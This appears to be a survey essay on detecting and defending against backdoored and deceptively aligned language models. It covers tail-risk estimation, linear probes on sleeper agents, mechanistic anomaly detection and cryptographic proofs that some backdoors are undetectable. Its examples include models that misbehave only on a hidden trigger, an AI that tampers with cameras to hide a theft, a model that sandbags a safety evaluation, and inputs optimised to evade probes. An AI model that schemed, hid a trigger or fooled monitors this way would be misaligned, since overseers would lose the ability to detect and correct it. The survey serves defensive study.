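The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, wants to estimate how often a model would do something harmful even if nobody can find an input that makes it do so. It proposed this in ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Let $M$ be a model, $D$ a distribution of inputs, and $C$ a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

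$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,].$$

The main motive for estimating very small probabilities of harmful outputs is deceptive alignment. A model that behaves well only when it classifies an input as a test will probably misclassify a test occasionally, so it should be more likely than a benign model to produce a harmful output on test-like inputs. Both probabilities may be far too small to measure by sampling, but ARC argues that a rough estimate could be enough to tell the two models apart, because complex harmful actions hardly ever happen by chance.

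Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, describes a model that checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet and behaves normally if it isn't. A tester could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but the model might detect inconsistencies in the details. Hilton suggests randomising the president's name and other details, so that some article in the resulting distribution might be convincing even if the tester can't write one that is. An estimator could then detect the hidden branch without anyone having to find that article.

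The experiments in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* are much simpler. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of short texts, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. Each token was drawn independently. The rare event was that one particular target token was the model's most probable next token.

For each distribution, ARC chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. It had measured these probabilities with a very large number of samples, but the methods under test could use only about 65,000 runs of the model. For an event with probability $10^{-7}$, that many random inputs have less than a 1% chance of producing it even once.

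The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Suppose the model outputs $t$ only if three positions hold particular tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability of this event is $10^{-9}$. If $q$ raises each token's probability to 1 in 10, the event happens in 1 of every 1,000 samples. Each success gets a weight of $10^{-9}/10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$, so the average is still $10^{-9}$. A run of 65,000 samples would include about 65 successes and give a typical error of around 12%.

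Nobody knows in advance which tokens to favour. One of ARC's methods uses gradients to estimate how much each token raises the score of $t$, and treats the positions separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high score for $t$. The first method did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. For example, a model might output $t$ only if the last two tokens are the same, and scoring each position separately can't capture that pattern.

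ARC compared these with activation extrapolation, which uses ordinary samples to model the activations and then calculates how often that model would produce the event. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the score of $t$ and the highest score. The better version splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, $a$ and $b$, and assumes that they are independent, so it can pair every $a$ with every $b$. This turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones, or 65,000 into more than 4 billion, and a sorting method counts the successes without checking every pair.

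Both importance sampling methods beat both versions of activation extrapolation. Of those two versions, the one that splits the vectors did better than the one that uses a bell curve, which barely beat always guessing the best constant. The results varied considerably between the eight distributions.

ARC nevertheless prefers methods that use the model's internal structure, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that is easy to calculate. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. Importance sampling would also fail on a backdoor that responds only to inputs with a certain hash, because it could not find such an input.

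The experiments are also far from the problem that motivates them, because they concern a single forbidden token, which a filter could easily block. Real harm may involve a long answer or a series of actions, and the detector $C$ would have to recognise it. ARC suggests that another language model could serve as $C$, for instance by judging whether the output contains buggy code. A defender would still have to decide which kind of harm to look for, as she does when she scans for a trigger.

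### Estimates without samples

ARC has since concentrated on matching or beating random sampling by analysing a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an idealised example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to see all three together. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each probability separately with a few million inputs and multiply the results.

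ARC conjectures that a comparable shortcut exists for every network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Given a short enough explanation of the network's structure, an algorithm should be able to estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation could be as large as the network and make no sense to a human. It must also be possible to find to be useful, and ARC hopes to build it up alongside the network during training.

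The strongest result so far is in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. An MLP is a basic network whose layers each connect fully to the next. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts with the mean, variance and other statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any particular input. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated the probability of a rare event to within 30% when the event was 100 times too rare to measure with a comparable number of samples.

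However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. The method starts with bell-curve approximations and tracks small departures from them, but training can create departures that it doesn't track. A backdoor would be one such departure, since the trigger detector is a specific structure that matters only on rare inputs. ARC says its methods must work on trained networks to be useful in practice.

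Assuming independence between layers can also give completely wrong answers. ARC describes a network whose first layer computes an unpredictable bit from the input. The second layer computes the same bit again and outputs 1 if the two agree, so the output is always 1. An estimator that doesn't track how the first layer computed its bit treats the two bits as independent and gives a probability of 0.5. The error could be much larger for a backdoor that checks several signs of the same fact. If 20 signs always appear together in 1% of inputs, multiplying their probabilities gives $10^{-40}$ instead of 0.01.

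*Returning to ARC*, an announcement by the organisation's executive director, gives the work about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes it obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of neural networks very probably exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical.

### The trigger that no test distribution contains

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until early 2025, is much more pessimistic in an essay also called *Low Probability Estimation*. One of his objections is that the probability of misbehaviour can depend on facts about the world, such as what people write, in which case nobody can calculate it from the weights. Suppose that a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears twice in 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three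 occur together with a probability of $8\times10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

ARC answers that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's knowledge. If the model has learned that the properties go together, its weights should reflect this. Matolcsi accepts this as a reasonable standard in principle, but says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it means for most behaviours. A model seldom has any estimate of how often it will misbehave. If it misbehaves only after a signal and has an estimate of when the signal will come, extracting that estimate is the older problem of extracting a model's knowledge.

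Paul Christiano started ARC's research agenda, and his most difficult case for a defender is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that nobody has been able to factorise. The model can check the factors by multiplying them. But a tester can't put them in a prompt, and a random 1,024-bit number has a probability of roughly 1 in $10^{308}$ of being one of them. Even a perfect estimator would therefore give a negligible risk on any ordinary test distribution, and training the model to lower that estimate would have no noticeable effect on the backdoor.

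ARC concedes that its methods will miss some triggers of this kind. If the trigger is an input that the testers don't know about or can't create, the distribution they design may not include it. ARC hopes to deal with this by understanding the future inputs "as well as the AI system" does, but Matolcsi knows of no worked-out proposal for doing so.

Hilton suggests a possible way around the difficulty. We can describe a distribution, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, without being able to produce an example from it. Prompts containing the factors of RSA-2048 could be described in the same way, and an estimator that works from the model's structure might be able to use the description. But the tester would first have to suspect this particular trigger, and she could then also look for the part of the network that multiplies the numbers.

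Matolcsi also doubts that low probability estimation will work on realistic outputs. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words and asking how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you", an ending it could reach through a vast number of different stories. In *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, a discussion of ARC's proposal, one commenter notes that models that reason in text have to pick one token after each step. Methods designed to follow smooth changes through a single run of the network may not work across these abrupt choices.

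When Matolcsi wrote, importance sampling had outperformed ARC's method in ARC's main experimental result. The later work on random networks compares ARC's method with plain random sampling, not importance sampling, so it doesn't reverse that result. It also doesn't address the objections about trained models, long outputs or unforeseen triggers.

### Probes on sleeper agents

Monitoring a model's activations when the trigger arrives can reveal the backdoor at work, even if nobody foresaw that trigger. One way to do this is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the same kind of model in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024).

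Their probes needed no examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour. The team asked the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded the activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If these activations are $h_{\text{yes}}$ and $h_{\text{no}}$, the probe gives a new input with activations $h(x)$ the score

$$s(x) = (h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}})^\top h(x).$$

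A higher score means the activations on the new input lie further in the "yes" direction. The scores separated inputs on which the model would misbehave from other inputs, with an AUROC above 0.99.

This may have been an unusually easy case. The team that planted the backdoors had trained each model to switch between two very different policies according to one condition. A network trained this way might well represent the switch as a single prominent direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues say they don't know whether deception that arose by itself would look the same. A model might also misbehave because of many small considerations, with no single direction representing the decision.

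Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested generalisation more directly in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then applied them to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in more realistic situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

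Those models had no planted trigger, so the results show that a probe trained on one kind of deception can detect another, not that it can detect an unknown backdoor. A false positive rate of 1% would also be a serious problem. If a model handles a million requests a day and only one contains a trigger, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

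An attacker can also try to hide from the probe. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues optimised inputs to make a model comply with harmful requests while keeping its activations ordinary. They could often reduce the share of harmful requests that a probe caught from 100% to 0%, while the model still complied 90% of the time. On a more complex task, writing database code, hiding from the probe made the model perform worse.

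None of these probes can show before deployment that a model has no backdoor. If a defender runs one on 10,000 prompts without the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and the scores may look normal. The defender could instead disturb the activations, as Ren and Li did with noise in image classifiers. Latent adversarial training searches for a disturbance that makes a language model misbehave and trains the model to resist it. The search doesn't require a real input, but it may produce activations that no input could cause, in which case a harmful output doesn't show that the model has a trigger.

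### Outputs with an unusual cause

A probe for deception still requires guessing what the misbehaviour will look like inside the network. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid this by comparing the internal cause of each output with the causes of trusted outputs. If a model normally grants access because a password is correct, but today does so because the request contains a strange phrase, the output is the same but the cause is different. Such a detector could flag the RSA-2048 trigger when it arrived, even though no tester could have produced it.

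*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, another of Matolcsi's essays on ARC's plans, explains the idea with an AI system that guards a diamond. During training, cameras show the diamond in its vault because the system has protected it. Later, the system steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras to show the same picture. A detector that had learned the usual explanation for the picture should register that this explanation no longer applies.

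It is hard to decide how unusual a cause must be before a detector should flag it. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the system defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. Nothing like this happened in training, so a detector might flag the defence as readily as the theft. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a robber brings a somewhat unfamiliar drill. Others at ARC expect them only in stranger situations, but no working algorithm exists to settle the disagreement.

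A broader definition of "usual" would reduce the false alarms but might let the attack through. For example, a scheming model could behave well in training because that helps it gain power, then misbehave later for the same reason. A backdoor planted with poisoned examples is easier to detect, because clean and triggered behaviour needn't share a motive or an internal cause.

ARC has also considered a version in which a slow but trusted model defines what counts as normal. The detector would have to predict whether a faster, untrusted model agrees with the trusted one, without running the trusted model each time. Matolcsi compares this to matching the activations of a strong chess program with an exhaustive search of all possible moves. The two may often choose the same move, but there is little reason to expect their internals to correspond.

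For cases like the cameras, ARC has proposed checking what would happen if the system took only some of its planned actions. If it planned to tamper with the cameras, tampering with only half of them would make them contradict each other, whereas carrying out half of an honest defence would normally just let the thief succeed. But if the thief tries to tamper with the cameras, an honest system that protects only half of them would produce the same contradiction, and the test would wrongly flag it.

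Experiments have used simpler definitions of an anomaly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studied models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when a particular name appears in the prompt. It tested many detectors that compare a model's internal features on a new input with its features on trusted inputs. Some detectors separated the error-producing contexts from normal ones well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

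Keenan and colleagues' detector, which compares each new input with trusted ones under small changes to the model's parameters, did better on several backdoored language models. Its accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the trusted inputs. If they include triggered examples, the detector may treat the backdoor as normal, and if they leave out a legitimate kind of request, it may flag requests of that kind.

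## Are there backdoors that no efficient test can find?

Researchers have proved that, under some standard cryptographic assumptions, certain kinds of network can contain backdoors that no efficient test can reliably detect, even one that reads every weight. But no proof yet rules out a test that distinguishes backdoored networks from deep networks trained in the usual way. A defender has a better chance of deciding whether a particular input is the trigger, though for some functions that is infeasible too.

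### Different distributions that no feasible test separates

The total variation distance limits what any detector can achieve, but it doesn't account for computing time. For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret seed of 256 bits into a million bits that look like coin tosses. Only $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings can come from the generator, so the distance between its outputs and real coin tosses is almost 1. A test that tried every seed would tell them apart almost perfectly. But trying all of the roughly $10^{77}$ seeds is infeasible, and nobody knows a feasible shortcut for a well-designed generator.

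Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. For a test $A$ that returns 1 when it flags a network $\theta$, the advantage is

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\theta)=1 \mid B] - \Pr[A(\theta)=1 \mid C]\bigr|,$$

the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any such power. The likelihood ratio may still be enormous for every backdoored network, but the defender can't calculate it.

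### The 2022 proofs

Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers gave the first formal definitions and proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their definition, the attacker's training process produces a network and a secret key. The key lets the attacker change the network's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish these networks from those produced by the honest training process.

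The first result applies to any network and covers a defender with query access. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original, a defender would have to forge a signature. This is infeasible even with access to the weights, so no efficient form of trigger inversion can succeed. But someone who inspects the weights may still see that the network checks signatures, and so discover the backdoor.

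The second result covers a defender who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to two kinds of network with one hidden layer, one using cosines and the other ReLUs. In both, the hidden layer's weights are random and training adjusts only what comes after them. The attacker follows the honest procedure except that the random numbers come from a different source. For the cosine network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that also underlies much post-quantum cryptography. For the ReLU network, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden among many randomly connected points.

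Both proofs work by reduction, showing that an efficient test for the backdoor would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The problem is to tell whether a list of numbers is pure noise or noise with a faint hidden pattern. Someone who uses the list as the network's random weights and finishes the training honestly gets a clean network if the list is pure noise, and a backdoored one if it has the pattern. Running the test on the network would therefore show which kind of list it was.

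The argument applies to any efficient test, whether it measures local volume, curvature or outlying weights, uses a classifier trained on thousands of examples, or relies on a method nobody has invented yet. However, it doesn't cover networks whose hidden layers learn from data. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. One weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

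The consequence for the harmful region $H$ is clearest with an idealised training algorithm whose networks never change their answer after a small change to the input. Here $H$ is the set of networks in which a small change can alter the answer to any input. Honest training then never ends in $H$ and the attacker's training always does, so the two distributions don't overlap. Even so, if the attacker's version is undetectable, no efficient test can distinguish its networks in $H$ from the honestly trained ones outside $H$.

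### How far the proofs reach towards ordinary networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand, which developers might want in order to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof needs a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two similarly sized programs that behave identically. The known methods for this are far too slow for real networks. The guarantee also compares obfuscated backdoored networks with obfuscated clean ones, so a buyer can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated networks.

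Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger guarantee that holds even against defenders with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million input numbers compressed to 100, this bound is 0.01, so no test could have a detection rate more than about one percentage point above its false positive rate.

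This backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a distant one that the network maps to almost the same output, so a system that compares images may treat two quite different ones as alike. Unlike a usual trigger, it doesn't let the owner force an answer of their choice.

If every backdoored network contains such pairs of inputs and the distance is 1%, at least 99% of honest networks must contain them too. The attacker's networks therefore hardly differ from honest ones, and in this case there is no separate harmful region to detect. The attacker's advantage is knowing where the pairs are, since finding them from the weights would mean solving a hard lattice problem.

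In the accompanying experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 numbers into 256. That makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ 0.57, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee much, and they leave a precise estimate to future work. They also report that someone without the key to the 2022 cosine network can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the key's owner gains less than the 2022 paper suggested.

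Two other papers from May 2026 deal with the kinds of image classifiers people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for pre-trained classifiers, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. On CIFAR-10, their backdoors had an attack success rate above 93% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 across the paper's experiments.

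The guarantee depends on what counts as a clean network. Nobody knows the distribution of naturally trained weights, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has random noise added to some weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that training would not naturally produce this noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the copy gives the same label as the original on every input, so a sound detector has to pass it. That is right for a detector that must never wrongly flag a clean network. But if honest developers rarely add such noise, a defender could flag every network that has it and raise few false alarms. The theorem doesn't show that the defender would fail to notice the noise.

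Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison but don't prove their claim. They argue that any network that separates classes already has internal directions an attacker could exploit, so a backdoor need not add new structure. Detecting one would require distinguishing two unknown distributions of weights, which they conjecture is infeasible in practice. They consider only defenders who have no clean version of the model, so the conjecture doesn't cover comparison with a base model.

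| Work | Networks | Clean networks used for comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer with random weights | Honestly trained networks of the same kind | Proved if lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, followed by obfuscation | Obfuscated clean networks | Proved if one-way functions and the obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | Honestly trained networks of the same kind | Proved, even for unlimited computing power |
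| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | The original with noise added | Proved if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Naturally trained networks | Conjectured |

### Poisoned data can't carry a secret rule

All the attackers in the table control more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who only supplies poisoned examples is more limited. Suppose the trigger is a rule that covers a vast number of inputs, such as a style of writing. If ordinary training can learn this rule from $m$ examples labelled as triggered or not, a defender with $m$ such examples can use the same training to get a network that recognises triggers. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoned examples to teach a rule that this defender could not learn.

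Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this argument. The attack success rate and the defender's success in reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the rule was a version of a hard cryptographic problem.

The result covers reconstructing a rule but not detecting that a model has one. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution, but may have no triggered examples before an attack. Kaneko also assumes that the secret reaches the model only through the labels, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or, as in the 2022 cosine and ReLU networks, tampers with the random numbers.

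### Judging an input instead of a model

The impossibility results apply to a defender who must judge the network before she sees a trigger. Judging inputs at run time can be easier. With the signature backdoor, a defender without the secret key can't create a valid signature, but if she has found the signature check in the weights, she can run it on each incoming input and reject any that pass.

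Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this task as a game. It uses a class of functions $\mathcal F$, each of which gives the answer 0 or 1 to every input:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class.
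4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a new random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger.
5. The defender, who can read the function and sample its values on random inputs, accepts or rejects the input she received.

She should accept in the first case and reject in the second. The backdoored function is valid if

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*),$$

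and the defender wins automatically if she receives a backdoored function that isn't valid. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

Defence is possible because the attacker must choose $f$ before the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original. Even a random trigger wouldn't help if the attacker saw it before choosing $f$. For example, in the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other input. The backdoor would then remove an unusual output at the trigger instead of adding one, and the defender could hardly do better than guess.

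### The game with 20 inputs

Suppose there are 20 equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 20, and the class contains 21 step functions. The function $f_k$ outputs 0 on inputs below $k$ and 1 on all others. Let $\varepsilon$ be 5%, so $f^*$ may differ from $f$ on only one input.

The attacker starts with $f_{11}$, and the trigger turns out to be 16. The backdoored function has to give 0 to input 16, but every step function that does so also gives 0 to inputs 11 to 15. It therefore differs from $f_{11}$ on at least six inputs and isn't valid. Only triggers 10 and 11, on either side of the step, allow a valid change. The attacker fails on the other 90% of triggers, so a defender who accepts everything wins with probability

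$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.9 = 0.95.$$

She could instead reject the two inputs next to the step. This would catch every valid backdoor but wrongly reject 10% of clean inputs, so she would again win 95% of the time.

Now let the class contain all $2^{20}$ functions on the same inputs. The attacker tosses a coin for each input to choose $f$, then changes only its value at the trigger. Whether given $f$ or the changed function, the defender sees 20 coin tosses and a random input, so no method can win more than half the time.

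The two classes differ in their VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 20 for the class of all functions but 1 for the step functions, because no step function outputs 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one.

### Why the VC dimension decides the outcome

If the defender has unlimited time, the VC dimension $d$ determines the best confidence she can guarantee, up to a constant factor:

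$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

She can therefore win with near certainty only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Her best guaranteed chance of winning, according to the constants in the proof, is between 98.5% and 99.95% when $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

To check an input, the defender takes a small random sample of inputs and uses the suspect function's outputs on them to predict the output on the input being checked. She repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output.

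Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no inputs the attacker changed. With about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples, the chance of including a changed input is at most 20%, so most votes use only values of the original function. The sample must also be large enough to predict well. An earlier theorem by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth gives a prediction method whose error rate is at most about $d$ divided by the number of examples. A sample can meet both requirements only if $d\varepsilon$ is small. In the example above, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the prediction error is at most 0.5%. Because the trigger is random, the original function's value at the trigger is as predictable as its value at any other random input.

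For the opposite bound, the attacker uses a set of $d$ inputs on which every pattern of values is possible, as in the class of all functions on 20 inputs. Knowing the values at the other inputs then doesn't help predict the value at the trigger.

A confidence of 98.5% may still not be enough in practice, because the proof allows a false positive rate of up to 1% in this example. Clean inputs and triggers are equally likely in the game, but where triggers are rare, most alarms at that rate would be false.

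### When the defender has limited time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. But some classes have an efficient learning algorithm that will probably find an approximately correct function from a feasible number of random examples. The defender can use that algorithm for her votes instead, so every class that is efficiently learnable in this sense is also efficiently defendable.

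A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if it can't be learned. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that are too irregular to learn. Any two of them differ on about half of the inputs, so an attacker can't find one close enough to the original to serve as its backdoored version. The example is contrived and assumes that programs can consult a shared table of random answers.

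Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the different bits the tree checks on an input and reject the input if the count exceeds a limit. For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, the limit is 16.

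To see why this works, suppose the trigger's path checks $a$ bits in the original tree and $b$ in the backdoored one. Every input that agrees with the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the two trees disagree on every such input. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total, and that fraction must be at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-10}$, $a+b$ is at least 34. For a random trigger, $a$ is at most 16 at least 99% of the time. In those cases $b$ is at least 18, so the defender rejects the trigger. A random input to a clean tree exceeds the limit at most 1% of the time.

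This defence examines how the function computes one answer and doesn't learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. Such defences may be hard to extend. For logical formulas, a defender could look for steps that receive an unusual combination of inputs. This wouldn't work on a formula Thomas Read found, which has a backdoor on a single input even though every step receives every combination at least one time in eight. The defender would have to simplify the formula before an unusual combination appeared.

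For polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can make two circuits that differ only on the trigger, and an efficient defender can tell them apart at most negligibly better than by guessing. The circuit's answers look random to anyone without a secret key, so she can't predict the right answer on the trigger, and the obfuscation hides the changed answer. A defender with unlimited time would win this game, because changing a single input makes $\varepsilon$ exponentially small.

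### Training in the role of the attacker

The game was partly meant as a model of deceptive alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to a model that behaves well everywhere, and the backdoored function to one that behaves well only while its inputs indicate that it is in training. The trigger is any input indicating that it is no longer in training. The training process takes the attacker's place, since nobody plants this backdoor.

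On this analogy, the result for unlimited computing power looks encouraging. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of parameters, and ARC assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion. If the two models disagreed much more often than once in $d$ inputs, the bad behaviour would appear repeatedly during training, which would remove it. A deceptive model that survives training should therefore have a small enough $\varepsilon$ for the defender to win.

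But ARC doubts that the voting method would work on a deceptive model. The method relies on a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Training new models to cast the votes could also reproduce the deception, since similar training produced it. Other ways of favouring a "more normal" model have the same difficulty if deceptive strategies are simple and general.

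The negative result for circuits also applies only partly to trained networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are still very hard to understand, and this might hide a trigger in a similar way. In the theoretical case, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. A developer can observe all of training, including the data, and ARC suggests that this might serve as the equivalent of the key, but nobody has shown how to use it. ARC proposes variants of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker can choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

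### Defence without detection

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working, for example by verifying the training. A client who specifies the data and the algorithm could require a cryptographic proof that the provider followed them. The backdoors in the 2022 cosine and ReLU networks would pass that check because they require tampering only with the random numbers, so the client must also supply or certify the randomness. Producing such proofs takes much more computation than the training itself. They also don't help a client who relies on the provider to decide how to train the network.

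Further training is a less dependable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss. A backdoor in the converted network would survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

Their own defence adds random noise to each input several times and averages the network's answers. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, the average is nearly the same with or without the trigger. The network is guaranteed to stay accurate only if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input, and the error grows with the amount of noise. The defender also needs to know how large the trigger can be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

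*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) replaces the smoothness condition with assumptions about the type of function. As Christiano and colleagues summarise it, the defender only queries the suspect network and tries to produce answers that are accurate on average. Efficient methods exist for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For another class, defined by its large Fourier components, the defender can produce an entire clean model.

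When the correct function $g$ is exactly linear, a defender can correct a network's answer without knowing whether anything is wrong. Linear here means that $g(x+r)=g(x)+g(r)$, where addition wraps around like a clock, so $x+r$ is uniformly random whenever $r$ is. To find $g(x)$, the defender picks $r$ uniformly at random, queries the network on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the network is wrong on one input in 1,000, her result is wrong at most two times in 1,000, even when $x$ is the trigger. She almost never queries the network on the trigger itself. A language model's answers have no such simple relation to each other, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

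A certified detector, by contrast, gives a verdict on the network, with a proven limit on its errors. A limit on false positives is fairly easy to obtain. If a defender has 99 clean networks from the process that would have produced a clean suspect, and flags the suspect only if it scores higher than all of them, she will wrongly flag a clean suspect at most 1% of the time, whatever the score measures. A guarantee of catching backdoors needs further conditions, for instance on the size of the trigger. Without them, it would contradict the cryptographic results, since an efficient detector with a 1% false positive rate detects an undetectable backdoor only about 1% of the time.

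### Open problems

UK AISI asks for a more general way to make undetectable backdoors, with less special structure than the cosine network. The 2026 papers partly answer this, but each still needs a fixed random layer, an artificial comparison or an unproved conjecture. With a full answer, defenders would know whether the limits on detection apply to the networks they receive.

Another problem, which the agenda describes as a central theoretical challenge, is to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Such a class would show that run-time defence can work where learning-based methods fail. One candidate that Christiano and colleagues suggest is the class of circuits whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input size. This class is not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, but whether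 it is efficiently defendable is unknown.
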